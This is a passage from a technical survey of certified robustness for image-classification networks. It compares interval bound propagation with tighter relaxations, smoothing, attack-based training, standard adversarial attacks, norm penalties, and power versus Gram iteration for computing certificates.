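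| Relaxation | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training with it | Loss can jump | Highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |

The hBox relaxation treats linear layers exactly but uses intervals for ReLUs that may switch. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound. The loosest relaxation produced the best network, and the two tightest produced the worst. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. CROWN-IBP beat it only with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, by 41.1% to 40.4%.

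Good weights for the tighter relaxations must exist. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it would certify every image that IBP certifies on the best IBP-trained network. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore reach at least 86.8%. It reached 83.7%, so gradient descent failed to find those weights. A relaxation that gives tighter bounds on a fixed network does not necessarily guide training better.

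### Jumps and sensitivity in the training loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the loss as the weights change, since some relaxations make it jump. Consider the one-unit network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable number w between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is always 1, which IBP finds. CROWN also gives 1 while w is at most 0. Once w is positive, CROWN switches its lower line from 0 to x + w, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and following the gradient slowly increases w, because the gradient doesn't reflect the jump to 1 that a small decrease in w would produce.

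hBox has a different jump. For ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), its lower bound falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 neither unit can switch any more, so hBox treats both exactly and the bound leaps to 0.

Sensitivity is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. For ReLU(x + w), IBP's upper bound is 1 + w, a straight line. DeepZ's lower bound is λl = (w² − 1)/2, already a curve after one unit. In later layers, λ is a ratio of such polynomials, and the complexity multiplies. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree of the polynomials in this ratio when the first layer's weights move along a line. With three layers of weights, each 100 units wide, the degree is 1 for IBP and can reach 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. Such a function can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

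The table fits this account, since every relaxation except IBP has at least one of the two defects. But this is weak support, because the table has only five relaxations and any defect that IBP alone lacks would fit equally well. The account also doesn't explain the order of the others, since CROWN-IBP has both defects and still did better than DeepZ, which has one.

A controlled experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening the interval before every ReLU. One version widened each end by a fixed amount. The other varied the amount in a sawtooth pattern between zero and that same value, which made the bounds tighter but introduced jumps. With a maximum widening of 2, the fixed version reached 73.4% certified accuracy. The sawtooth version reached 78.3% when the jumps were far apart, but only 11.3%, about what a constant guess achieves,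 when they were a thousand times closer together. With few jumps, the extra tightness helped more than the jumps hurt, but many jumps ruined training. When the maximum widening was only 0.01, all versions reached 85% to 86%.

Jovanović and colleagues systematically modified existing relaxations to remove their defects, but repairing one property usually damaged another. For example, they made CROWN continuous by keeping its choice of lower line constant, which made it much looser. None of the modified relaxations trained better networks than IBP.

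### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tight relaxations outperform looser ones. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to them. The paper proves that this average has no jumps if the loss doesn't grow too fast, and that its local optima are less sharp.

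In the one-unit example, CROWN's bound has a slope of 1 at w = 0.1, and following it leads away from the jump. Averaging over changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes the slope about −0.2, and following that leads across the jump to where the bound is 1.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The first, PGPE, samples 256 sets of weights in opposite pairs and updates the network's weights using the differences in their losses. It needs no gradients but is very slow. The table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer convolutional network. The same complete verifier checked every network, whichever relaxation was used in training.

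| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four cases. It also beat ordinary IBP training at the two smaller radii, but scored about three points lower at the larger radii. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger regularisation that loose bounds provide.

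Besides smoothing, the starting weights may have contributed to the change in order. The PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks, while the ordinary runs started from random weights scaled to keep the intervals small. Interval bounds are usually very loose on adversarially trained networks, so this start may have put IBP at a disadvantage.

The second method, RGS, averages the gradients at just two randomly shifted sets of weights and otherwise uses the ordinary training settings. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, it raised CROWN from 90.0% to 91.9% and lowered IBP from 91.2% to 90.5%, so the order changed here too. But averaged gradients don't reflect a jump. In the one-unit example, they give a slope of about 0.6 at w = 0.1, which still leads away from the better side. The improvement with RGS therefore supports smoothing in general more than the claim that jumps caused the problem.

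RGS is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, which allowed tests on a five-layer network. At small radii, CROWN with RGS gave the best certified accuracy of all the methods tried on that network, including 54.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But CROWN reached 53.2% there without smoothing, compared with 45.4% for IBP, so the paradox was already absent on this larger network. CROWN still takes too much computation to train the seven-layer network that most recent work uses, but IBP does not.

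Results from careful tuning also suggest that tighter bounds help more at the smaller radius. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for good training settings on the seven-layer network, including the relative weight of CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds and plain intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, keeping weight on the tighter bounds worked best, and CROWN-IBP certified up to 60.9% of images, compared with 56.0% for IBP. At 8/255, the weight on the tighter bounds had to fall almost to zero by the end of training, and IBP was ahead by about one percentage point.

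### Deliberately unsound training

Networks trained with IBP are easy to verify but inaccurate. In the three-layer CIFAR-10 experiment at 2/255, the verifier certified 37.69% of images for the IBP-trained network, and the network classified 37.70% correctly under attack, so a better verifier could have certified at most 0.01 percentage points more. The larger loss was in accuracy on unperturbed images, which was only 48%.

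Adversarial training has the opposite problem. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.3% accuracy at 2/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Many of the others may be robust even though the verifier couldn't prove it.

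The two methods bracket the quantity that robust training would ideally minimise:

loss at the perturbation an attack finds ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from intervals.

The leading methods train on a loss between the attack loss and the interval-bound loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. CC-IBP averages the score differences and then computes the loss. SABR runs an attack, draws a small box around the point it finds, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the allowed region, and propagates only that box through the network.

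A smaller box reduces the interval error. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a box from 0.9 to 1 gives [−0.1, 0.1], which is much closer to the true value of 0 than the [−1, 1] for the whole region. But the calculation leaves out every x outside the box, where another function might have its worst perturbation. The resulting loss can fall below the true worst case, so the estimate is unsound.

An overly optimistic estimate of the loss during training doesn't make any certificate false, because the certificates come from a separate check after training. A sound verifier checks the whole region around each test image, using fast bounds first and then branch and bound, and counts the image as uncertified if time runs out. If the training estimate was too optimistic, the verifier certifies fewer images.

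On CIFAR-10, training departed further from a valid bound at the smaller radius. At 2/255, De Palma gave the interval term in CC-IBP a weight of 0.01, and SABR's box was 1% as wide as the full region. At 8/255, the weight was 0.5 and the box was 70% as wide.

The certified result depends more on the verifier when the interval term is smaller. In figures that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the original MTL-IBP networks, CROWN alone certified 51.4% of images at 2/255, while complete verification certified 63.2%. At 8/255, where intervals had more influence on training, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%. The interval term can also be too small. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) gradually reduced its weight on Tiny-ImageNet. Certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, while ordinary accuracy and accuracy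 under attack kept rising.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The two newest methods in the table add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the certified network, or student, learns to imitate. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the student to match, on a perturbed image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives on the original. Both add an interval term to keep the student verifiable. The figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen and colleagues' tuned networks. Each cell gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then certified accuracy.

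| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2%, 56.0% | 51.0%, 35.4% | 32.1%, 21.6% |
| SABR | 80.2%, 64.4% | 54.9%, 35.0% | 40.6%, 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.2%, 35.3% | 39.8%, 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6%, 64.6% | 55.1%, 35.5% | 43.8%, 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7%, 56.9% | 54.8%, 40.4% | 25.7%, 18.2% |

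These radii are ℓ∞ distances, so the percentages aren't comparable with the ℓ2 results for networks such as LipNeXt.

At the two small radii, mixing attacks with intervals certifies about nine more images per hundred than IBP and improves ordinary accuracy. The differences among the mixed methods are much smaller. AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by half a point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining with new random seeds can change results by about that much. Melis and colleagues report a lead of 5.4 points after training both methods themselves, but they used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and their CC-Dist run scored almost five points below De Palma's own result.

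On Tiny-ImageNet, tuning mattered more than the new methods. MTL-IBP had scored 27.7% in an earlier benchmark. Adding a teacher raised the best result to 28.2%, while retuning plain MTL-IBP raised it to 30.7%.

Most of these numbers are probably somewhat too high as predictions for new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using the test images. This does not invalidate the certificates for individual images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10, holding out a fifth of the training images for tuning instead, and at 2/255 the trade-offs were worse for every method. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

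At 8/255, other training methods for ReLU networks have barely improved on IBP, whose tuned result is within half a point of the best. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP certifies 94.0%, the same as AD-CERT. SortNet, a specialised architecture with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, does more than four points better at 8/255 but falls well behind the mixed methods at the smaller radii. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at large ℓ∞ radii and suggests trying teachers with Lipschitz networks next.

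## What strong attacks do to regularised networks

Attacks need no bound, so they can test networks that have no useful certificate, including those trained with soft penalties.

### How the attacks search

Most attacks search for the perturbation within a given radius that raises the loss the most. Finding it exactly is too hard, so each attack uses an approximate search that needs less computation.

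The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image x in a single step. It treats the loss as a linear function whose slope is g, the gradient of the loss at x. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, this linear function increases most when every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss, which gives x + ε·sign(g).

A real network's loss is curved, so one long step can miss an error closer to the original image. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and the network errs only when a certain pixel is 3 to 5 levels darker. FGSM makes the pixel 8 levels darker, where the prediction is correct again, and fails. An attack that moves 2 levels at a time succeeds on its second move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses small steps like these. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance and repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest,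 returning to the nearest permitted point whenever it goes too far. Restarting from other random points gives it more chances to find an error.

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a short perturbation δ instead of fixing its size in advance. It minimises the squared length of δ plus a weighted term that stays positive until a wrong class has the highest score, and it tries several weights.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The first uses the log-loss, and the second uses a ratio of score differences that doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled. The ratio matters because a network with a margin of 200 has a log-loss so close to zero that a computer may round its gradient to zero, which leaves the first version with no direction to follow. The third attack,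 FAB, searches for the shortest perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the scores. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes the ensemble as a widely accepted standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, is based on it.

Adding another attack can lower the measured accuracy but cannot raise it. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of a hundred and another fools images 31 to 50, accuracy is 60% under the first alone, 80% under the second alone, and 50% under both together. The same applies to extra steps or restarts, as long as earlier successes are kept. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortened the standard test to save computation, using three attacks and a quarter of the test images, and reports accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the leaderboard.

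Researchers can check the results of one attack against those of another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a separately designed attack, matches AutoAttack on leading networks. This makes a large undiscovered weakness in those networks less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Parseval networks under a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks against FGSM alone. They measured the size of a perturbation by its signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), so a lower ratio means a larger perturbation. The perturbation's L2 norm is 1% of the image's at a ratio of 40 and 2.2% at 33. The table gives accuracies for 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-100. For the last three rows, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with FGSM-perturbed images.

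| Training | Unperturbed | Ratio 50 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| Parseval, plain residual sums | 81.07% | 70.33% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
| Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 79.23% | 67.06% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| Parseval with plain sums, adversarial | 80.34% | 69.27% | 53.21% | 52.60% |
| Parseval, adversarial | 80.19% | 73.41% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

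Without adversarial training, the full Parseval network was the most accurate at every perturbation size. At a ratio of 40, its accuracy was 55.41%, almost 11 points higher than the ordinary network's. The weighted averages in its residual blocks seem to matter as much as the orthogonality. With plain sums instead, the Parseval network was less accurate than the ordinary one at a ratio of 33, by 1.5 points here and by almost 6 on CIFAR-10.

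Adversarial training alone scored slightly higher than Parseval training alone at a ratio of 40, and much higher at 33. Combining the two helped against small perturbations but failed against the largest, at a ratio of 33. At that ratio, the adversarially trained Parseval network scored 39.56%, 12 points below the adversarially trained ordinary network and slightly below the Parseval network without adversarial training. Cisse and colleagues call the combination effective against large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training raised the Parseval network's score from 69.10% to 84.53%, but the ordinary network with adversarial training reached 84.87%.

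The gains on SVHN, the house-number dataset, were under one point at a ratio of 40. For fully connected networks, Parseval training consistently beat weight decay and matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

All these figures come from a weak test, with perturbations that were small by current standards. For an image with a root mean square pixel value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a ratio of 40 dB allows a change of about 1.3 brightness steps per value, and 33 dB allows about 2.9. The usual ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 allows 8 steps, which corresponds to a ratio of 24 dB.

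FGSM was also a poor match for Parseval training, which aims at ℓ2 robustness, because it changes every pixel value by the same magnitude. If the loss is linear and its slopes are normally distributed, such a change raises the loss only about 80% as much as the best perturbation of the same ℓ2 length. Even a single-step attack designed for ℓ2 would therefore have been stronger.

### An iterated attack on SVHN

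Tsuzuku and colleagues repeated the SVHN comparison using the Carlini–Wagner attack and ℓ2 perturbations. They trained a 16-layer wide residual network in four ways, one of which used the published Parseval settings. The largest perturbation had a length of 1.0, which would change each pixel value by 4.6 brightness steps if spread evenly.

| Training | Unperturbed | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 |
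|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.31% | 72.38% | 20.98% | 2.02% |
| Parseval | 98.30% | 71.35% | 17.92% | 0.94% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.27% | 73.66% | 20.35% | 1.39% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38% | 86.90% | 55.11% | 17.69% |

Parseval training did slightly worse than ordinary weight decay at every size. The table gives one figure per method and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so we can't reliably rank the first three. But all three collapse at a size of 1.0, and none shows a useful benefit from controlling the weights.

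The attack ran for 100 iterations without random restarts, so a more thorough search might lower any of the figures. This matters much more for Lipschitz-margin training, whose 17.69% might not hold up, than for Parseval training, which is already at 0.94%. The Parseval network was also a re-implementation by researchers proposing a competing method. Cisse and colleagues might have tuned it better, although it matched the other networks on unperturbed images.

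Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Lipschitz-margin training includes batch normalisation in its bound, while in the other networks the batch-normalisation layers can cancel the constraints on the weights. It also rewards a large margin relative to the Lipschitz constant, which the other methods don't. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

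The same network's median certified radius was about 0.029, but the attack failed on more than half of the test images with perturbations of size 0.5. For a typical image, the shortest perturbation found was therefore at least 17 times the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a version with a higher target radius and some layers replaced. Its median certified radius rose above 0.08, but its accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 86%.

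### Norm penalties under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang tested other ways of controlling layer norms on CIFAR-10 with four common image networks. They compared weight decay, clipping each layer's singular values at a chosen maximum, and their own method, norm decay, which adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the loss. They left out Parseval training because it controls the norm of the reshaped kernel rather than that of the convolution.

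Under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255, every network's accuracy was close to zero, so Liang and Huang reduced the radius to 1/255 to see any differences between the networks. They tested each method at four strengths, giving 16 settings in total. The table gives accuracy under attack at 1/255.

| Network | No penalty | Best of 16 settings | Strongest weight decay | Strongest clipping | Strongest ℓ1 norm decay | Strongest ℓ∞ norm decay |
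|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 34.3% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

The strongest setting of every method lowered accuracy under attack on all four networks. Milder settings sometimes helped, by up to 6 points on ResNet-18, but choosing the best of 16 results after the attack exaggerates the benefit. On RegNetX, all 16 settings did worse than using no penalty.

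The penalties often improved accuracy on unperturbed images. With the strongest weight decay, RegNetX's accuracy on these images rose from 91.8% to 93.6%, but its accuracy under attack fell by 11 points. Liang and Huang suggest that small norms leave the network fewer ways to fit the data, so it keeps its accuracy by becoming less flat around the images. Tsuzuku and colleagues' explanations for SVHN may also apply, because none of these penalties rewards a margin and networks of these types usually contain batch normalisation.

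Liang and Huang also trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training, and found that the layers' ℓ∞ norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks. Networks can therefore become much harder to attack without having small layer norms. This fits their proof that a robust classifier may have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, and it suggests that the product bound is a poor guide to robustness when training doesn't control the bound.

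### An ℓ2 network under an ℓ∞ attack

Liang and Huang also attacked a network that uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty. It was the best CIFAR-10 network released by Li, Haque and colleagues, and its convolutions are orthogonal by construction. Its accuracy was 72.2% on unperturbed images and 8.4% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 59.5% under attack for the best networks of the time. Liang and Huang cite the result as a reason to doubt that controlling norms is effective.

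The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the network's constraint and the attack use different distances. The constraint limits the effect of ℓ2 perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

This is about 12 times the usual certified radius of 36/255, so the attack's success contradicts no certificate at that radius.

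A Lipschitz constraint also does not in itself make robustness at 1.74 impossible. A network with a constant of 1 would need a margin of about 2.46, and CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart for an ideal classifier to certify 2.29 for most of them. Training had not produced such a classifier and was not designed for a radius that large.

The 59.5% came from networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The networks trained with norm penalties are a closer comparison, and they had almost no accuracy left at the same radius. The orthogonal network did better than those, though its accuracy on unperturbed images was much lower. As Liang and Huang point out, it also has a different activation, so its norms may not explain the improvement.

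The result shows that a network built for one distance may give little protection under another. Someone who needs robustness to changes of 8/255 per pixel value should not rely on an ℓ2 constraint at 36/255.

### Penalising sensitivity at the data

A global bound covers the whole input space, most of which contains no images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann argue in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) that a global penalty will therefore have its largest effect in the empty regions, where even an ideal classifier's output may change sharply.

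They instead penalise the network's slope at each training image. Near an image x, as long as no ReLU switches on or off,

F(x + δ) = F(x) + Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all the scores with respect to all the pixel values. The largest change in the scores that a small ℓ2 perturbation can cause is its length times the spectral norm of J. Roth and colleagues add the square of this norm to the loss. They compute it with power iteration, applied to the whole network instead of to one layer.

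This penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Suppose the attack looks for the perturbation of length at most ε that changes the scores the most, and no unit switches within that distance. The largest change is then exactly ε‖J‖, so training against the perturbation is equivalent to penalising the norm. Roth and colleagues prove that the search for the perturbation and the search for the norm also take the same steps, if PGD uses an unlimited step size before returning to the permitted region. They prove similar results for other combinations of distances. The equivalence is only approximate for larger perturbations, where units switch.

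The proof also helps explain why a single attack step is often not enough. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, computed in one backward pass through the network. The resulting direction raises the loss, but it is usually not the one in which the scores are most sensitive. Iterated attacks make repeated passes, and their perturbations end up closely aligned with the most sensitive direction.

Roth and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a 28-layer wide residual network. They set the strength of each penalty so that accuracy on unperturbed images was about the same as with adversarial training. The smaller network's accuracy on these images was 84.6% with the penalty at the data, 83.6% with ℓ2 adversarial training and 81.5% with a global spectral norm penalty, compared with 93.5% for ordinary training.

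Under a ten-iteration PGD attack, the penalty at the data points was as effective as adversarial training across a range of perturbation sizes. The global penalty barely improved on ordinary training, even though it lowered the smaller network's accuracy on unperturbed images by 12 points. Estimating the layer norms with ten power iterations per training step instead of one made no difference.

The Jacobians at the test images show the same contrast. Adversarial training and the penalty at the data greatly reduced their singular values, but the global penalty hardly changed them. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the global penalty has no connection with the data. Another possible reason is that their networks used batch normalisation. The Jacobian of the whole network includes those layers, but a penalty on the weight matrices does not cover them.

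Unlike a valid global bound, a penalty at the data measures the slope only at the training images, so a network could be flat at an image and steep just beside it. Roth and colleagues checked for this by measuring the slope at increasing distances from test images, in random and adversarial directions. The slope stayed low throughout the range used in training. They also found that fewer units switched near the images than in an ordinary network, but the penalty had no such effect around random inputs far from the data.

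These measurements are good evidence that the penalty works as intended, but they don't bound the slope at every point near every image. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack, although Roth and colleagues report that more iterations didn't change their conclusions.

### Adversarial training optimises a lower bound

Adversarial training tries to solve a problem with two parts. The inner part finds the perturbation within ε of each training image that causes the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss:

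minimise over θ the average of max { loss at x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

As Brau and colleagues explain, an attack only approximates the inner maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

The loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can reduce it without reducing the worst case. Suppose the true worst-case loss at an image is 2.0 and the attack finds a perturbation with a loss of 0.8. Training might bring the 0.8 down to 0.3 by making the network flatter around the image, which would probably reduce the worst case too. It could also reach 0.3 by reshaping the loss so that the attack's gradient leads away from the high-loss region, leaving the worst case at 2.0.

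The inequality behind Parseval training gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss, so reducing a valid version of that bound far enough forces the worst-case loss down. But the bound may be too loose to reduce that far without losing accuracy, or the penalty may not control the network's true Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training does not rely on a loose upper bound, which may be why its networks do so much better under attack.

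The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on how well the inner search finds damaging perturbations. Cisse and colleagues used one-step perturbations for adversarial training and then tested the networks with FGSM. The high accuracies, such as 84.87% on CIFAR-10, are weak evidence of how the networks would do under PGD, because training may have taught them to resist only the kind of perturbation FGSM finds.

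A strong search during training doesn't guarantee robustness on new images either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack on test images peaks just after the learning rate is first reduced and then falls as training continues. During that decline, the network can keep getting better at resisting perturbations of its training images.

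### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

A valid certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those that future attacks might find, whereas surviving an attack shows only that one search failed. Improved attacks have broken defences that survived earlier ones, even though the networks themselves had not become weaker. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a prominent early defence, and that Athalye and colleagues found many defences from papers accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference inadequate soon after the papers were accepted.

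The guarantee covers only the threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1, about seven times the usual certified radius of 36/255, although a person might not notice it. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, point out that a machine can't distinguish small perturbations from large ones, so both can be equally serious for security.

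Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are comparable only at the same distance measure and radius. The closest match is on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, for which *VanillaBench* lists 98 networks from RobustBench. In a copy of the leaderboard from March 2026, *Auto-ART* (2026) gives a 70-layer wide residual network 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.7% on unperturbed images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a 94-layer network in first place, so 66.1% is not the record. SortNet's certified accuracy at the same radius is 40.4%, which is at least 25 points below the best accuracy under attack.

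The two figures describe different networks, so they don't bracket the true robust accuracy of either. The 66.1% may include images on which a better attack would succeed, and SortNet may be robust on images that it can't certify. The networks may also differ in actual robustness, because training for a certificate restricts a network more than training against an attack does.

At 2/255 the difference is smaller. De Palma's adversarially trained network kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while AD-CERT reaches 65.1% certified accuracy. De Palma trained that network as a teacher for a certified one, so other adversarially trained networks may do better and widen the difference.

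RobustBench and certified results usually use different ℓ2 radii. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses 0.5, while the certified results for LipNeXt and BRONet go no higher than 108/255, or about 0.42. On ImageNet, RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, while the certified results use ℓ2.

An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate with a smaller radius. Dividing LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 108/255 by √3072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.95/255. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at that radius is 55.8%, about nine points below AD-CERT's 65.1% at the slightly larger radius of 2/255. Certifying 8/255 this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest in those CIFAR-10 results.

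## Checks of whether computed certificates are valid

A loose bound makes a network look less robust than it is, but a faulty calculation can certify inputs on which an attacker can still fool the network. The certificate formula is proven, but the program that computes its norms can underestimate them.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo use power iteration to estimate layer norms. To estimate the spectral norm of a matrix M, power iteration starts with a vector v of length 1, usually random, and computes the length of Mv. It then replaces v with MᵀMv, rescales it to length 1 and computes the length of Mv again. Each round increases the share of v that lies along directions with larger singular values, so v gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most.

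The matrix M = diag(2, 1) has spectral norm 2. If the iteration starts from v = (1, 1)/√2, the first estimate is the length of Mv = (2, 1)/√2, which is √2.5, or about 1.58. The next vector points along (4, 1) and gives 1.96, and the one after that gives 1.997. All these estimates are too low, because the spectral norm is the greatest length M can give a vector of length 1. A program that stopped at 1.58 would report a certified radius 26% too large. If it made the same error in each of ten layers, the radius would be more than ten times too large.

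Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, tested it on 100 random matrices of 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. It needed more than 2,000 rounds to converge fully, and up to 5,000 in some runs. It may never reach the largest singular value if the start vector is perpendicular to the direction the matrix stretches most. In the example, starting from (0, 1) gives an estimate of 1 after every round.

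Power iteration can also invalidate a bound that is valid in theory. Singla and Feizi's four-way bound on a convolution's norm is a proven upper bound, but their program computes the four matrix norms by power iteration. For one layer of a ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues got a bound of 2.03, although a separate power iteration on the convolution reached 2.05.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which is never below the largest singular value. Replacing M with MᵀM squares every singular value, so the largest increasingly dominates the sum. After n replacements, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix. For diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, the bounds after zero, one and two replacements are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping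 early overestimates the norm, so the certified radius is smaller than necessary but still valid.

Gram iteration starts with the largest relative overestimate when all the singular values are equal, which is the goal of Parseval training. A 128 × 128 orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 11.3. Eleven iterations reduce the overestimate to about 0.1%. By then, a singular value of 2 would have become 2²⁰⁴⁸, too large for the usual 64-bit number format. The program therefore rescales the matrix at each step, and it must undo the rescaling at the end for the bound to hold.

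For convolutions with wrap-around edges, the method runs on the small matrix at each spatial frequency. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends it to zero-padded convolutions by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself.

Leino and colleagues considered underestimates during training harmless as long as the final certificates used a true upper bound. They specified running GloRo's power iteration to convergence at test time, but even then it does not give a proven upper bound.

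### A formally verified certifier

A proof on paper doesn't guarantee that a program carries out the proven calculation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, therefore wrote a GloRo-style certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a mathematical specification. Their end-to-end specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, any input that produces those scores keeps its class under every perturbation of length up to ε.

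Like the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, the certifier bounds the slope of each score difference separately. It multiplies upper bounds on the hidden layers' norms by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

The program computes the norm bounds by Gram iteration in exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them off at 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method that also approaches the true value from above.

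The proof takes a few standard mathematical facts as given, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

### Flaws in GloRo's reference implementation

Tobler and colleagues also found three ways to make GloRo's published code issue false certificates.

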